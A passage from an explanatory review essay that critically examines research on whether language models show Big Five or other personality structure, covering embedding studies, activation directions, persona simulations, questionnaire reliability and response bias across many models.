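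The stories were written from Big Five profiles, which largely explains that drop. GPT-4 wrote ten for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits, so the stories differed along five roughly independent lines, even after the researchers who compiled them removed any with obvious trait words. Any model that reads such stories well should produce about five large dimensions, even if it would organise descriptions of real people quite differently.

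The dimensions also match the Big Five less closely than the total of five suggests. The adjective with the largest weight on the "extraversion" dimension is "careless". On the "openness" dimension, the adjectives with the largest weights are "anxious", "introverted", "withdrawn" and "distrustful", with "daring" and "energetic" at the opposite end. None of the ten strongest words at the anxious end is an openness word, and "creative", the strongest openness word at the daring end, ranks below both "daring" and "energetic". A reader who saw only the words would probably name this dimension timidity.

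Suh and colleagues had another reason for calling it openness. They tested how well each dimension predicted the traits GPT-4 had been told to give each author. This one predicted high or low openness with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for extraversion and less for the other three traits. Perhaps GPT-4 tends to write people who are closed to experience as timid. If so, the dimension would predict the instructed trait correctly but describe GPT-4's stereotype of a closed person more than openness itself.

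Suh and colleagues report gains in prediction of up to 5% over a fine-tuned classifier and up to 21% over asking GPT-4 to score the traits directly. Both gains come from a separate regression, not from the five dimensions. They trained it on the correct trait labels, with the 100 log-probabilities as inputs. Its best version was right 91% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the classifier and 70% for direct scoring. Predictions from the five dimensions alone were right between 67% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. That is respectable for a method that used trait labels only to match dimensions to traits, but every version did worse than the classifier.

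### Warmth and competence inside a chat model

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) has a better human benchmark. It uses data from an online quiz in which volunteers gave about 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The researchers calculated the correlations between scales across 2,000 characters, then looked for the same pattern inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

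For each end of a scale, the researchers told Qwen to respond to ten everyday situations as each of five characters known for that trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for being cunning. Qwen responded to each situation three times per character, giving 150 responses for each end. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each response expressed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They recorded Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at one of its layers and averaged them over the remaining responses for each end. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction for the trait, made up of 3,584 numbers.

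The researchers obtained directions for 385 scales and correlated every pair. These correlations agreed well with those from the human ratings, correlating with them at 0.77. When the trait labels were shuffled, the agreement fell to about zero. The figure was still 0.71 after the researchers excluded pairs within groups of near-synonyms. Such pairs could have inflated the result, since any model that has learned that "friendly" means much the same as "warm" will get them right.

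Naming characters might also have raised the agreement, because Qwen could have learned from fan writing what people think of Baelish. On 220 scales where Geng and colleagues could compare the methods, agreement was 0.78 when the prompt named a character as well as the trait and 0.64 when it named only the trait, so most of the agreement remains without the characters.

Two components explained 59% of the variance among the directions. The larger component contrasts knowledgeable with ignorant, diligent with lazy and deep with shallow. The smaller one contrasts warm with cold and joyful with miserable. Geng and colleagues identify them with competence and warmth, which psychologists have found in people's impressions of others since the 1960s. Both components combine traits that the Big Five separates. For example, competence here includes diligence, which would normally belong to conscientiousness,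 and depth, which would normally belong to openness. Finer distinctions may well exist, since it took 21 components to explain 90% of the variance, but the study did not test whether rotating more components would recover the Big Five.

The researchers also tested whether the directions worked on text that Qwen hadn't written. They took dialogue from 256 characters they hadn't used to build the directions, and compared the profiles from Qwen's activations with human ratings of the characters. The median correlation was 0.33 across all 385 scales, and it was positive for 95% of the characters. The method seems to detect how a character talks more than what the character is like. For example, Little John, Robin Hood's companion, came out as cold because he speaks bluntly, although people rate him as warm.

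### Why the number of dimensions varies

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of material. Suh and colleagues used stories that differed on the Big Five traits and adjectives that Goldberg had selected in 1992 as markers of the same traits. Cutler and Condon used no stories, only words that Saucier and Goldberg had selected for familiarity. Finding five dimensions in material that psychologists have already sorted into five categories is much weaker evidence than finding them in unsorted material.

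The researchers also used different standards for a match. Suh and colleagues matched each dimension to the trait it predicted best, which doesn't require that trait's words to have the largest weights. Cutler and Condon compared the loadings of all the words. By that standard, Suh and colleagues would probably have recovered fewer than five traits, because their dimension of timidity and boldness would not count as openness.

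The method of grouping words was probably more important in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (Bouguettaya and Stuart, 2025), which converted each of 2,818 trait adjectives into a vector without placing it in a sentence. The study then used K-means clustering, which sorts words into a chosen number of groups, in this case six, by assigning each word to the group with the nearest average. The most cohesive group contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which share negative prefixes as well as negative meanings. None of the Big Five emerged.

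K-means isn't well suited to finding personality dimensions, because it looks for separate clumps. Suppose trait words differ in warmth and energy and are spread evenly around a circle, with warm opposite cold and energetic opposite sluggish. Principal component analysis will find those two dimensions. K-means will cut the circle into six slices and put "warm" and "cold" in different ones, even though they are opposite ends of the same dimension. Bouguettaya and Stuart say that other clustering methods gave similar results, and acknowledge that personality may not form clusters that K-means can detect. Their title is therefore too broad, and their result is weak evidence against the lexical hypothesis.

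They also argue that the Big Five describes language better than their own clusters do, but the evidence is mixed. When they counted trait words in Reddit comments, the Big Five showed interpretable differences between forums. A forum about ADHD had the highest share of conscientiousness words, and one about marriage had the highest share of neuroticism words. By contrast, one of their six clusters accounted for over 83% of trait words in most forums. But on 300 items from a Big Five questionnaire, the Big Five scored 0.312 for fit and the clusters 0.308, a negligible difference. The embedding model also had extra training on personality text, which Bouguettaya and Stuart concede may have favoured the Big Five.

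When Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the same 300 items into five clusters, they found matches for neuroticism and openness but not for extraversion. Cutler and Condon had found the reverse. The items are short descriptions of behaviour that psychologists wrote to measure the Big Five, so they may make worry and curiosity easier to separate than single adjectives do. The loss of extraversion is harder to explain, but Bouguettaya and Stuart suggest that the embedding model merged it with agreeableness, since people tend to see both traits as sociable.

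### Knowledge of people in models without a default character

Some of the models in these studies had no personality for the results to describe. DeBERTa fills in blanks and doesn't hold conversations. Suh and colleagues tested four Llama models both as base models, which have no default assistant, and after instruction tuning. In three of the four pairs, the dimensions from the base model predicted the writers' traits more accurately. If a model can reproduce the structure of human traits without having a default character, finding that structure in a chat model isn't evidence about its character.

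Cutler and Condon's 18 models differed mainly in how much they had learned about trait words. Larger and newer models gave clearer structures, and models compressed to save computing power gave poorer ones. A model trained to detect toxic comments produced a single dimension. These are differences in skill or specialisation, like one person judging character better than another, and they don't show which model is more agreeable or more careless in its own work.

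Geng and colleagues found a more direct sign that a model can know a trait without showing it by default. On 54 of their scales, one end was morally worse than the other. When they told Qwen to show a trait without naming a character, it failed to produce enough clear examples of the worse end on 18 of the 54. They attribute this to its alignment training, the further training that discourages harmful behaviour. When the prompt named both a character and the trait, there were no such failures. Qwen can therefore represent a wider range of traits than it tends to show as itself.

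Traits may also be structured differently in a model's activations than in its behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of the base model Qwen3-8B to have different traits and found six factors in their behaviour. Only one, empathy, reappeared above chance in the directions in which training had shifted the models' activations. This comparison used an early version of the dataset and one layer of the network. Because all 24 models were deliberately modified from the same base model, their differences may not resemble those between assistants from different developers.

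## Language models asked to play many different people

A model that has learned which human traits go together can use that knowledge to play characters. When one model plays hundreds of characters, its answers vary enough for researchers to run the statistical checks that psychologists run on people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) use this method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which makes the most thorough case for using the Big Five with language models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

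Serapio-García and colleagues accept that a model's questionnaire score might mean nothing. The answers might be inconsistent, or unrelated to how the model writes. But psychologists have the same worry about people, and they have standard tests for it. The researchers argue that if a model's scores pass those tests and match what the model writes, they are a sound measure of what the researchers call synthetic personality.

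### Fifty biographies and two questionnaires

The researchers took 50 short self-descriptions from an existing dialogue dataset. One begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." They combined each description with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer scale. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

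Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 scales of emotion, aggression, values and creativity. The model saw each item separately, so it couldn't use earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The researchers recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. This removed the randomness of sampling, so all the variation among respondents came from the prompts.

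For reliability, they required Cronbach's alpha and two related statistics to reach 0.70 on every scale. For convergent validity, a trait's scores on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more. For discriminant validity, that correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, they checked whether the scores related to the other 11 scales as they do in people, for example whether more agreeable respondents were less aggressive.

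The table shows results for some of the models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the alpha values are ranges across the five IPIP-NEO scales.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Alpha | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
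| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Yes | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. Every base model failed, and among the tuned models the larger ones generally did better. The best also did well on criterion validity. Flan-PaLM 540B's respondents who scored high on conscientiousness also tended to value achievement (a correlation of 0.74) and conformity (0.73), as conscientious people do.

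These are good results for simulated respondents, although the traits are less distinct than the convergent correlations suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the human Big Five as weakly intercorrelated, but different traits correlated at about 0.4 even in the best models. The study also used only 50 biographies, each repeated with 25 variations in wording. Fifty independent subjects are enough to trust a correlation of 0.90, but Flan-PaLM 62B only narrowly passed on discriminant validity and might well fail with 50 other biographies.

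The base models probably failed because they are bad at following instructions to adopt a character and choose from a scale, not because they know less about personality. In Suh and colleagues' study, base models usually predicted story writers' traits better than their tuned versions did. Serapio-García and colleagues note that validity improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and suggest that the same mechanisms are responsible. If so, the validity figures partly measure how well a model keeps a character in mind while answering questions.

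### Turning traits up and down

In the next experiments, the researchers described the traits in the prompt. They compiled 104 adjectives, mostly from Goldberg's research, and used qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set each trait at one of nine levels. The prompt for level seven extraversion describes a character as "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". Combining the five traits and nine levels with the same 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts.

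In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the whole five-point scale. The score of Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. The researchers used all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by an average of 2.53 points between the extremes, compared with 3.67 when the prompt set one trait at a time. Flan-PaLM 8B's scores moved by an average of only 0.62 points.

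The researchers recognised that checking questionnaires against other questionnaires was a weak test, so they also had the largest model in each of four families write social-media posts from the same 2,250 prompts. They scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained to estimate a writer's personality from status updates. Prompts for extremely high neuroticism produced posts full of words such as "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous". When prompted for extremely low neuroticism, Flan-PaLM 540B wrote that there was "not a cloud in my sky", in the voice of a 32-year-old who lives with his parents and plays video games.

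Questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the personality estimated from the posts. The researchers compare this with 0.38 in earlier research on people, and conclude that the questionnaires accurately predict how models behave.

This conclusion is too strong, because the prompts for both tasks contained the same adjectives, while the people in the earlier research were given no such prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they expected models to draw on deeper associations instead of copying the adjectives. Models may often have done this, but they did not in one of the paper's own examples. The researchers observe that characters with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views, and suggest that biases in the training data link the two. However, their prompt for extremely low openness includes the phrase "extremely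 socially conservative", so the model was following its instructions.

The experiment does show that the instructions affect free writing as well as multiple-choice answers. For someone designing characters, this is probably the most important result.

### Do five factors come back?

High reliability and validity on Big Five scales don't show that five is the right number of dimensions, because the scales determine in advance which items belong together. Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because repeating 50 characters with small changes in wording doesn't create enough independent variation. They ran it anyway, as an exploratory check, on the 13 models whose data met the usual requirements.

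In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did, although its two questionnaires had agreed at 0.80, so strong convergent validity does not guarantee a clear factor structure. The match was uneven even in the best models. For Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on the neuroticism factor correlated with the ordinary neuroticism scale at only 0.38. The researchers chose the rotation that gave the most interpretable result and set the number of factors at five. The analysis could therefore test whether the Big Five items fell into the five expected groups, but not whether four or eight groups would have described the answers better.

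Zhao, Iwai and colleagues built personas directly from Big Five questionnaire statements in *Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, a Japanese conference paper from 2025. They gave Mistral 7B one statement from a 120-item questionnaire, such as "Making friends easily", as its entire personality. The model then rated itself on the 60 items of another Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2. They repeated this for every statement and extracted five factors from the resulting table of 120 rows and 60 columns.

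Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of personality is similar to people's. The agreeableness and conscientiousness items support this conclusion, since all 12 agreeableness items loaded on one factor and eight of the 12 conscientiousness items loaded on another. The extraversion items fit it much less well. Those about being outgoing, assertive and full of energy loaded on the calm end of the neuroticism factor. The factor they label extraversion has only three extraversion items, about being quiet, seldom excited and happy to let others take charge. "Tends to be lazy" and "Tends to feel depressed, blue" also loaded on it, so lethargy would be a better name for its low end.

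### Getting out what went in

Even a perfect result from this design would be weak evidence, because the prompts already divide personality into five traits. Suppose a program has no information about people except which statements share a topic. Half the persona statements for each trait describe its high end and half its low end. For each persona, the program moves its answers on the matching trait one point up or down and answers everything else with the midpoint. Items about the same trait will then correlate perfectly, and items about different traits won't correlate. The correlation matrix of the 60 items will have five eigenvalues of 12 and 55 of zero, which is the cleanest five-factor structure possible. If the researcher adds persona statements and questions about long-windedness, the same program will produce six factors.

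The same objection applies to the prompts with 104 adjectives and to the stories Suh and colleagues used. It applies less to the 50 biographies, which are mostly about jobs, hobbies and food, although one person is "usually very shy" and another says people notice how organised they are. A model has to infer most of the personality from these biographies. Their partial recovery of the Big Five is therefore better evidence about the model's own associations than Zhao and colleagues' five factors are.

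*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, shows how easily the prompts can add or remove a dimension. The researchers repeated the English study behind HEXACO, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, but replaced the people with 310 characters played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote a biography for each character, with a name, age, occupation, hobbies, and two positive facts and one negative fact about the character's personality.

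In Mercer and colleagues' first set of characters, the negative facts were mild, such as "bad time management". No dimension of honesty appeared, and every character gave an identical rating for 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy". The researchers then changed how they generated biographies to get a wider range of faults. One pet carer in the new set "has a manipulative side". Dishonesty was now the first of ten factors, led by "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive". Both sets used GPT-4. The researchers think the change in the biographies is the most likely reason for the new factor, although the new set also had a much wider range of occupations.

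The study didn't find the Big Five in either set. A scree plot for the new characters suggested five factors, which the researchers named introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and provincial. Neuroticism and conscientiousness appeared only when the researchers extracted seven factors. They preferred ten factors because that solution had the highest average alpha, at 0.73. It split the emotional traits into three factors, one of which mainly contrasted "womanly" and "feminine" with "gentlemanlike" and "masculine".

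Ten may not be the right number of factors either. In the five-factor solution, alpha was at least 0.94 for the two factors whose strongest words all point the same way. For the other three, which mix opposites such as "unbold" and "forceful", it ranged from −0.56 to 0.15. This suggests that the researchers didn't reverse the scores for words at one end before calculating alpha. For example, if six words all load at 0.7, three of them negatively, alpha is 0.85 with reversal and −1.15 without. If so, choosing the solution with the highest alpha favoured factors made up of words from one end of a dimension, rather than the best description of the characters.

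### The characters or the model?

Mercer and colleagues also tested whether the characters' traits depended on the model playing them. They had GPT-4 answer a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as each character and compared the answers with the factors from its adjective ratings, finding an average absolute correlation of 0.77 across the six HEXACO traits. They then gave other models the same biographies and questionnaire and compared those answers with GPT-4's adjective ratings. The average absolute correlation was 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.71 for Phi-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3.2, the smallest of the four models.

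The researchers take this variation as evidence of biases specific to each model. That could explain Llama's result, although a small model may just be bad at playing characters. But replacing GPT-4 with Claude hardly changed which characters came out as honest or extraverted, so most of that variation must come from the biographies and from stereotypes that the models share.

These correlations can't detect a difference between models that shifts every character's score equally. If Claude made every character half a point more honest than GPT-4 did, the ranking of the characters and the correlation would stay the same. Someone choosing an assistant would want to know about that difference. A factor analysis of one model's characters can't detect it either, because it affects every row equally.

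### Why the simulation can still be useful

Defenders of this approach can reply that they don't need the Big Five to describe the default assistant. A game designer who asks for a timid innkeeper wants a character who stays timid. Serapio-García and colleagues also propose matching a chatbot's manner to its task, and using characters to test how other models respond to hostile users. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that rules about AI personality are pointless if regulators don't know what they're measuring.

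Simulated respondents may also be useful for studying people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched those in the human data (R² above 0.89). The models did substantially better than predictions based on how similar the items were in meaning. The prompts included Big Five answers here too, but this isn't circular in the same way, because the study tested relations with other scales that the prompts didn't supply.

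This reply works for the role-play question, as long as researchers check each use separately. Mercer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Muhua Huang and colleagues, in which characters with assigned traits took risks much as people with those traits do, but did not make the same choices in ethical dilemmas. A character that is convincing on a questionnaire and in one kind of decision may therefore still be a poor substitute for a person in another.

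Serapio-García and colleagues also recommend their method for auditing models before release to predict toxic behaviour, but the reply doesn't support that use. An auditor would presumably want to know how a model behaves for ordinary users, most of whom won't tell it to be extremely disagreeable. The experiments usefully show that a prompt can make a model hostile, but they don't show how hostile it is without such a prompt.

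### Personas without trait words

A better test of the role-play question would use biographies that describe a person's circumstances, such as their job, family and home town, but not their personality. The model would then act as each person in a wide range of situations, including ones that don't correspond to any Big Five trait, and the researchers would determine the number of factors from the data. None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Serapio-García and colleagues used biographies that came close to containing only circumstances, but they ran their factor analysis only on items from a Big Five questionnaire. Mercer and colleagues used a much broader list of adjectives, but their biographies included facts about personality.

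Finding five factors resembling the Big Five in such a study would be good evidence that the model organises its characters along those lines without being prompted to. The factors would still reflect the model's stereotypes of people, since the model might make every farmer conscientious and every musician open to experience, whatever real farmers and musicians are like. If other factors emerged, the Big Five would look more like something researchers had put into their prompts.

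If the researchers ran the same biographies through many models, they could average each model's behaviour over all its characters and look for dimensions along which those averages differ. One model might make everyone more polite, for example, and another more long-winded. That would be closer to a comparison of models, but a habit that appears whenever a model plays someone else may be absent when it answers as the default assistant.

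## Language models answering Big Five questionnaires as themselves

Without a persona prompt, a model gives nearly the same answers on every run, which leaves researchers little variation to analyse. Studies from 2023 and 2024 tested three models each and looked for variation within a single model. By 2026, researchers were testing dozens or hundreds of models and treating each one as a subject, which is necessary for studying how models answer by default.

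### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Most personality questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, which describe the low end of a trait. For extraversion, "I am extraverted" is forward-keyed and "I am introverted" is reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, researchers subtract the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so a high score always means more of the trait.

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues used reverse-keyed items to check whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered consistently. They gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, without personas, and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured agree bias, which is a respondent's average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after reversal. It is about zero for a consistent respondent and 5 − 1 = 4 for a program that strongly agrees with everything.

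People had an average agree bias close to zero, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. Only GPT-4's figure was within the ordinary human range, since about one person in nine had a larger bias. Sühr and colleagues argue that if a model's extraversion score depends on whether the items describe extraverts or introverts, the score is probably not very informative outside that questionnaire.

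The researchers also looked for the Big Five in answers to the BFI-2, which has 12 items for each trait. In human data, the items load on five components, one for each trait, and the reverse-keyed items have the opposite sign. None of the three models produced this pattern, with or without personas. In the test without personas, where the researchers had fixed the first answer, Llama 2's answers had only two components. This is weak evidence about Llama 2's default character, because the researchers had introduced the variation themselves. The components may mostly show how far a model's later answers follow its first one.

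A trait may still show in the answers of a respondent who tends to agree with everything. The BFI-2's designers added a factor for this tendency to their model of human answers, which then fitted acceptably or nearly so. When Sühr and colleagues added the same factor for the language models, the software found no solution under any prompt. They had only 100 completed questionnaires per setting, few for such a complicated factor model, but the result gives no sign that the Big Five structure is intact beneath the tendency to agree.

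### Scores that look meaningful

Peereboom and colleagues found similar problems outside the Big Five. Two GPT models' answers to the HEXACO questionnaire did not form sensible factors. They also used the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures psychopathy, grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage with items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". The scale came out in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so neither model could have learned how people answer it.

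Before a factor analysis, researchers check whether the items share enough variance to have any common factors. The human answers to this scale passed the check, but both models' answers failed it.

The average scores did not show what the factor analysis found. GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, and Peereboom and colleagues say that without that analysis, their main conclusion would have been that the model was dangerous.

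On the HEXACO questionnaire, both models produced a factor of reverse-keyed items, which may have been an early sign of response bias. If a model agrees more readily on some runs than on others, its scores on all the reverse-keyed items will rise and fall together, whatever the items are about. Peereboom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Rewriting the items

Perhaps the models answered badly because the items were written for people. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 44-item BFI and a 27-item measure of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy to suit language models. For example, they replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and changed an item about saying anything to get one's way to "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal".

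They then put the questions in 250 random orders and had the models answer them one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still visible. At a temperature of zero, a model's answers to a given question should vary only because of the order. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points per question. Answers to the rewritten questionnaires were about as unstable as answers to the originals, and the models spread their probability over more of the answer options. Unsuitable wording therefore can't fully explain the instability, although Tosato and colleagues describe their adaptations as preliminary.

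It is hard to tell how serious this instability is. A trait score averages the answers to several questions, so if the order affects each answer independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question becomes about 0.11 for an eight-item scale. Averaging won't remove the effect if an early answer pulls all the later ones in the same direction, which is possible in this experiment because the models could see their earlier answers. Even a shift of 0.1 can reverse the ranking of two assistants that score 0.1 apart, though it matters little if they are a whole point apart.

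Tosato and colleagues measured only questionnaire answers, and they had no human comparison group that answered the questions in hundreds of different orders. Their data therefore don't support their broad conclusion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

### How a response bias imitates a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They describe each answer as

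x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

Suppose three assistants are equally neurotic, all at the midpoint of 3, but have biases of −1, 0 and +1. Ignoring noise, they answer every item with 2, 3 and 4 respectively. If all the items are forward-keyed, those numbers become their neuroticism scores, and the first assistant appears calm while the third appears anxious. If half the items are reverse-keyed instead, the assistant that always answers 4 scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the others, for an average of 3. The other two also average 3, so the apparent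 difference disappears.

Bias can also make a scale look reliable. For example, assistants might differ only in bias on ten items, with bias and noise each making up half of each item's variance. If all ten items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates at 0.5 and Cronbach's alpha is 0.91. If five are reverse-keyed, then after scoring, the 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.5, but the other 25 correlate at −0.5. The average correlation is then −0.06, and alpha is −1.11. The table compares this with two other cases in which noise also makes up half the variance.

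| What the assistants differ in | Alpha, all ten items forward-keyed | Alpha, five of the ten reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.91 | −1.11 |
| 84% bias, 16% trait | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Trait only | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A researcher whose items are all forward-keyed can't tell these cases apart. Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions. An instrument is fully balanced when that proportion is a half. The idea also applies to behavioural tasks. If option B is always the risky choice in a set of gambles, a model biased towards the letter B will look like a risk-taker.

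### Fifty-six models, each treated as one respondent

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, one item per conversation at a temperature of zero, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average raw answers on the forward-keyed items with their averages on the reverse-keyed ones. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", so the correlation for neuroticism was −0.82 in people, but it was +0.68 in models. For the other traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.75 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

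Under their formula, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, the share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models also sometimes misread negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but using only the reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

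Small models weren't solely responsible for the bias either. Among the 46 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, showed less bias. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. These results are probably more relevant than the overall percentages to someone choosing between leading assistants, although ten models are too few for a separate analysis.

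Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, to the five personality scales. Among the models, the share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated at −0.95 with the apparent consistency of its items, compared with only −0.41 in people. The models' answers to instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, while their answers to balanced instruments had average correlations between items close to zero. The pattern among the models persisted when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, showed the models the earlier items or read the answers from the models' probabilities.

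These results undermine many reports that models have reliable traits. Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation in raw answers, not in Big Five scores, and scoring removes much of the bias when a scale has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a model's score is its trait level plus (33 − 27)/60, or a tenth, of its bias. If this formula is right, a bias that causes 84% of the variation in answers causes only about 5% of the variation in scores, because variance depends on the square of that fraction. The paper's title therefore fits questionnaires with mostly forward-keyed items much better than it fits the IPIP-NEO.

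With the bias removed, the models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits rather than showing distinct personalities. This doesn't necessarily mean they are moderately neurotic or moderately open, because a model that ignores the content of the items also ends up exactly at the midpoint. The remaining differences could partly reflect reading comprehension. In Tosato and colleagues' experiments, larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than smaller ones. If small models score near the middle because they respond to the format, and large ones score as calm because they understand the questions, a researcher could mistake a difference in ability for one in neuroticism.

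### Where the bias comes from

Sühr and colleagues suggested that models learn to agree because developers train them on human ratings, and raters may prefer models that agree with them. All three of their models leaned towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models and found that some tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, whereas a general habit of pleasing the user should have biased them all in the same direction.

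Favorable self-presentation doesn't explain the bias either. A model that presents itself as kind and calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". The formula counts this as a difference in the trait rather than as bias, because the model is responding to the content of the items. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open.

They also found that each model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of instrument, but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Models therefore differ consistently in how they use an answer scale. Few people would call this personality, but it is useful to know when a model rates essays or job applicants.

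The researchers suggest removing the bias by reversing the answer scale on half of the items, which would not require writing new ones. Nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the scale on every item did not help, because the bias still affected all the items in the same way.

### Small differences among 244 models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, or whether the items are relevant and suitable for what the researchers want to measure. The original items weren't valid enough for language models, but items adapted for the models could be. The researchers then gave the questionnaire that did best to 244 models from 49 families, a much larger sample than in the earlier studies.

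Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five questionnaires don't capture meaningful differences between models. How well the 3% figure supports this depends on the source of the other 97%. If it were all independent noise, averaging 100 scores for each model would raise the share due to differences between models to 76%, and researchers could tell many of the models apart. Averaging would not make the differences larger, however, and a change in the wording or order of the questions could easily outweigh them.

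The answers also failed to reproduce the five-factor structure. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so their scales were measuring nearly the same thing. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* similarly found a single dominant dimension across 50 models.

Training may be part of the reason. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits. Such a shift can make unrelated traits look like one. Suppose half the models in a sample are base models that average 3.0 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and half are tuned models that average 4.2 on both. Within each half, the two traits are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.2. Across the whole sample, they correlate at 0.90. If the factor analysis combined base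 and tuned models, some of the merging could have come from the difference between those two groups rather than from differences among assistants.

Even so, the shift is the most direct evidence that training produces the desirable profile seen in many models, and it helps explain why they differ so little.

### Repeatable profiles

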